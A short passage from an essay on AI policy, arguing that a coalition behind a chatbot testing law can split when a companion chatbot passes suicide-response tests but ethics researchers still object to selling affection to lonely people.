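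An agreement to support a testing law can also break down when circumstances change and its supporters' hidden disagreement starts to matter. If a companion chatbot passed every test of how it responds to suicidal users, a safety researcher might be content to see it released, while an ethics researcher might still object to a company selling affection to lonely people. The testing law would not settle this dispute, because its supporters had never needed to agree on what the tests were for.
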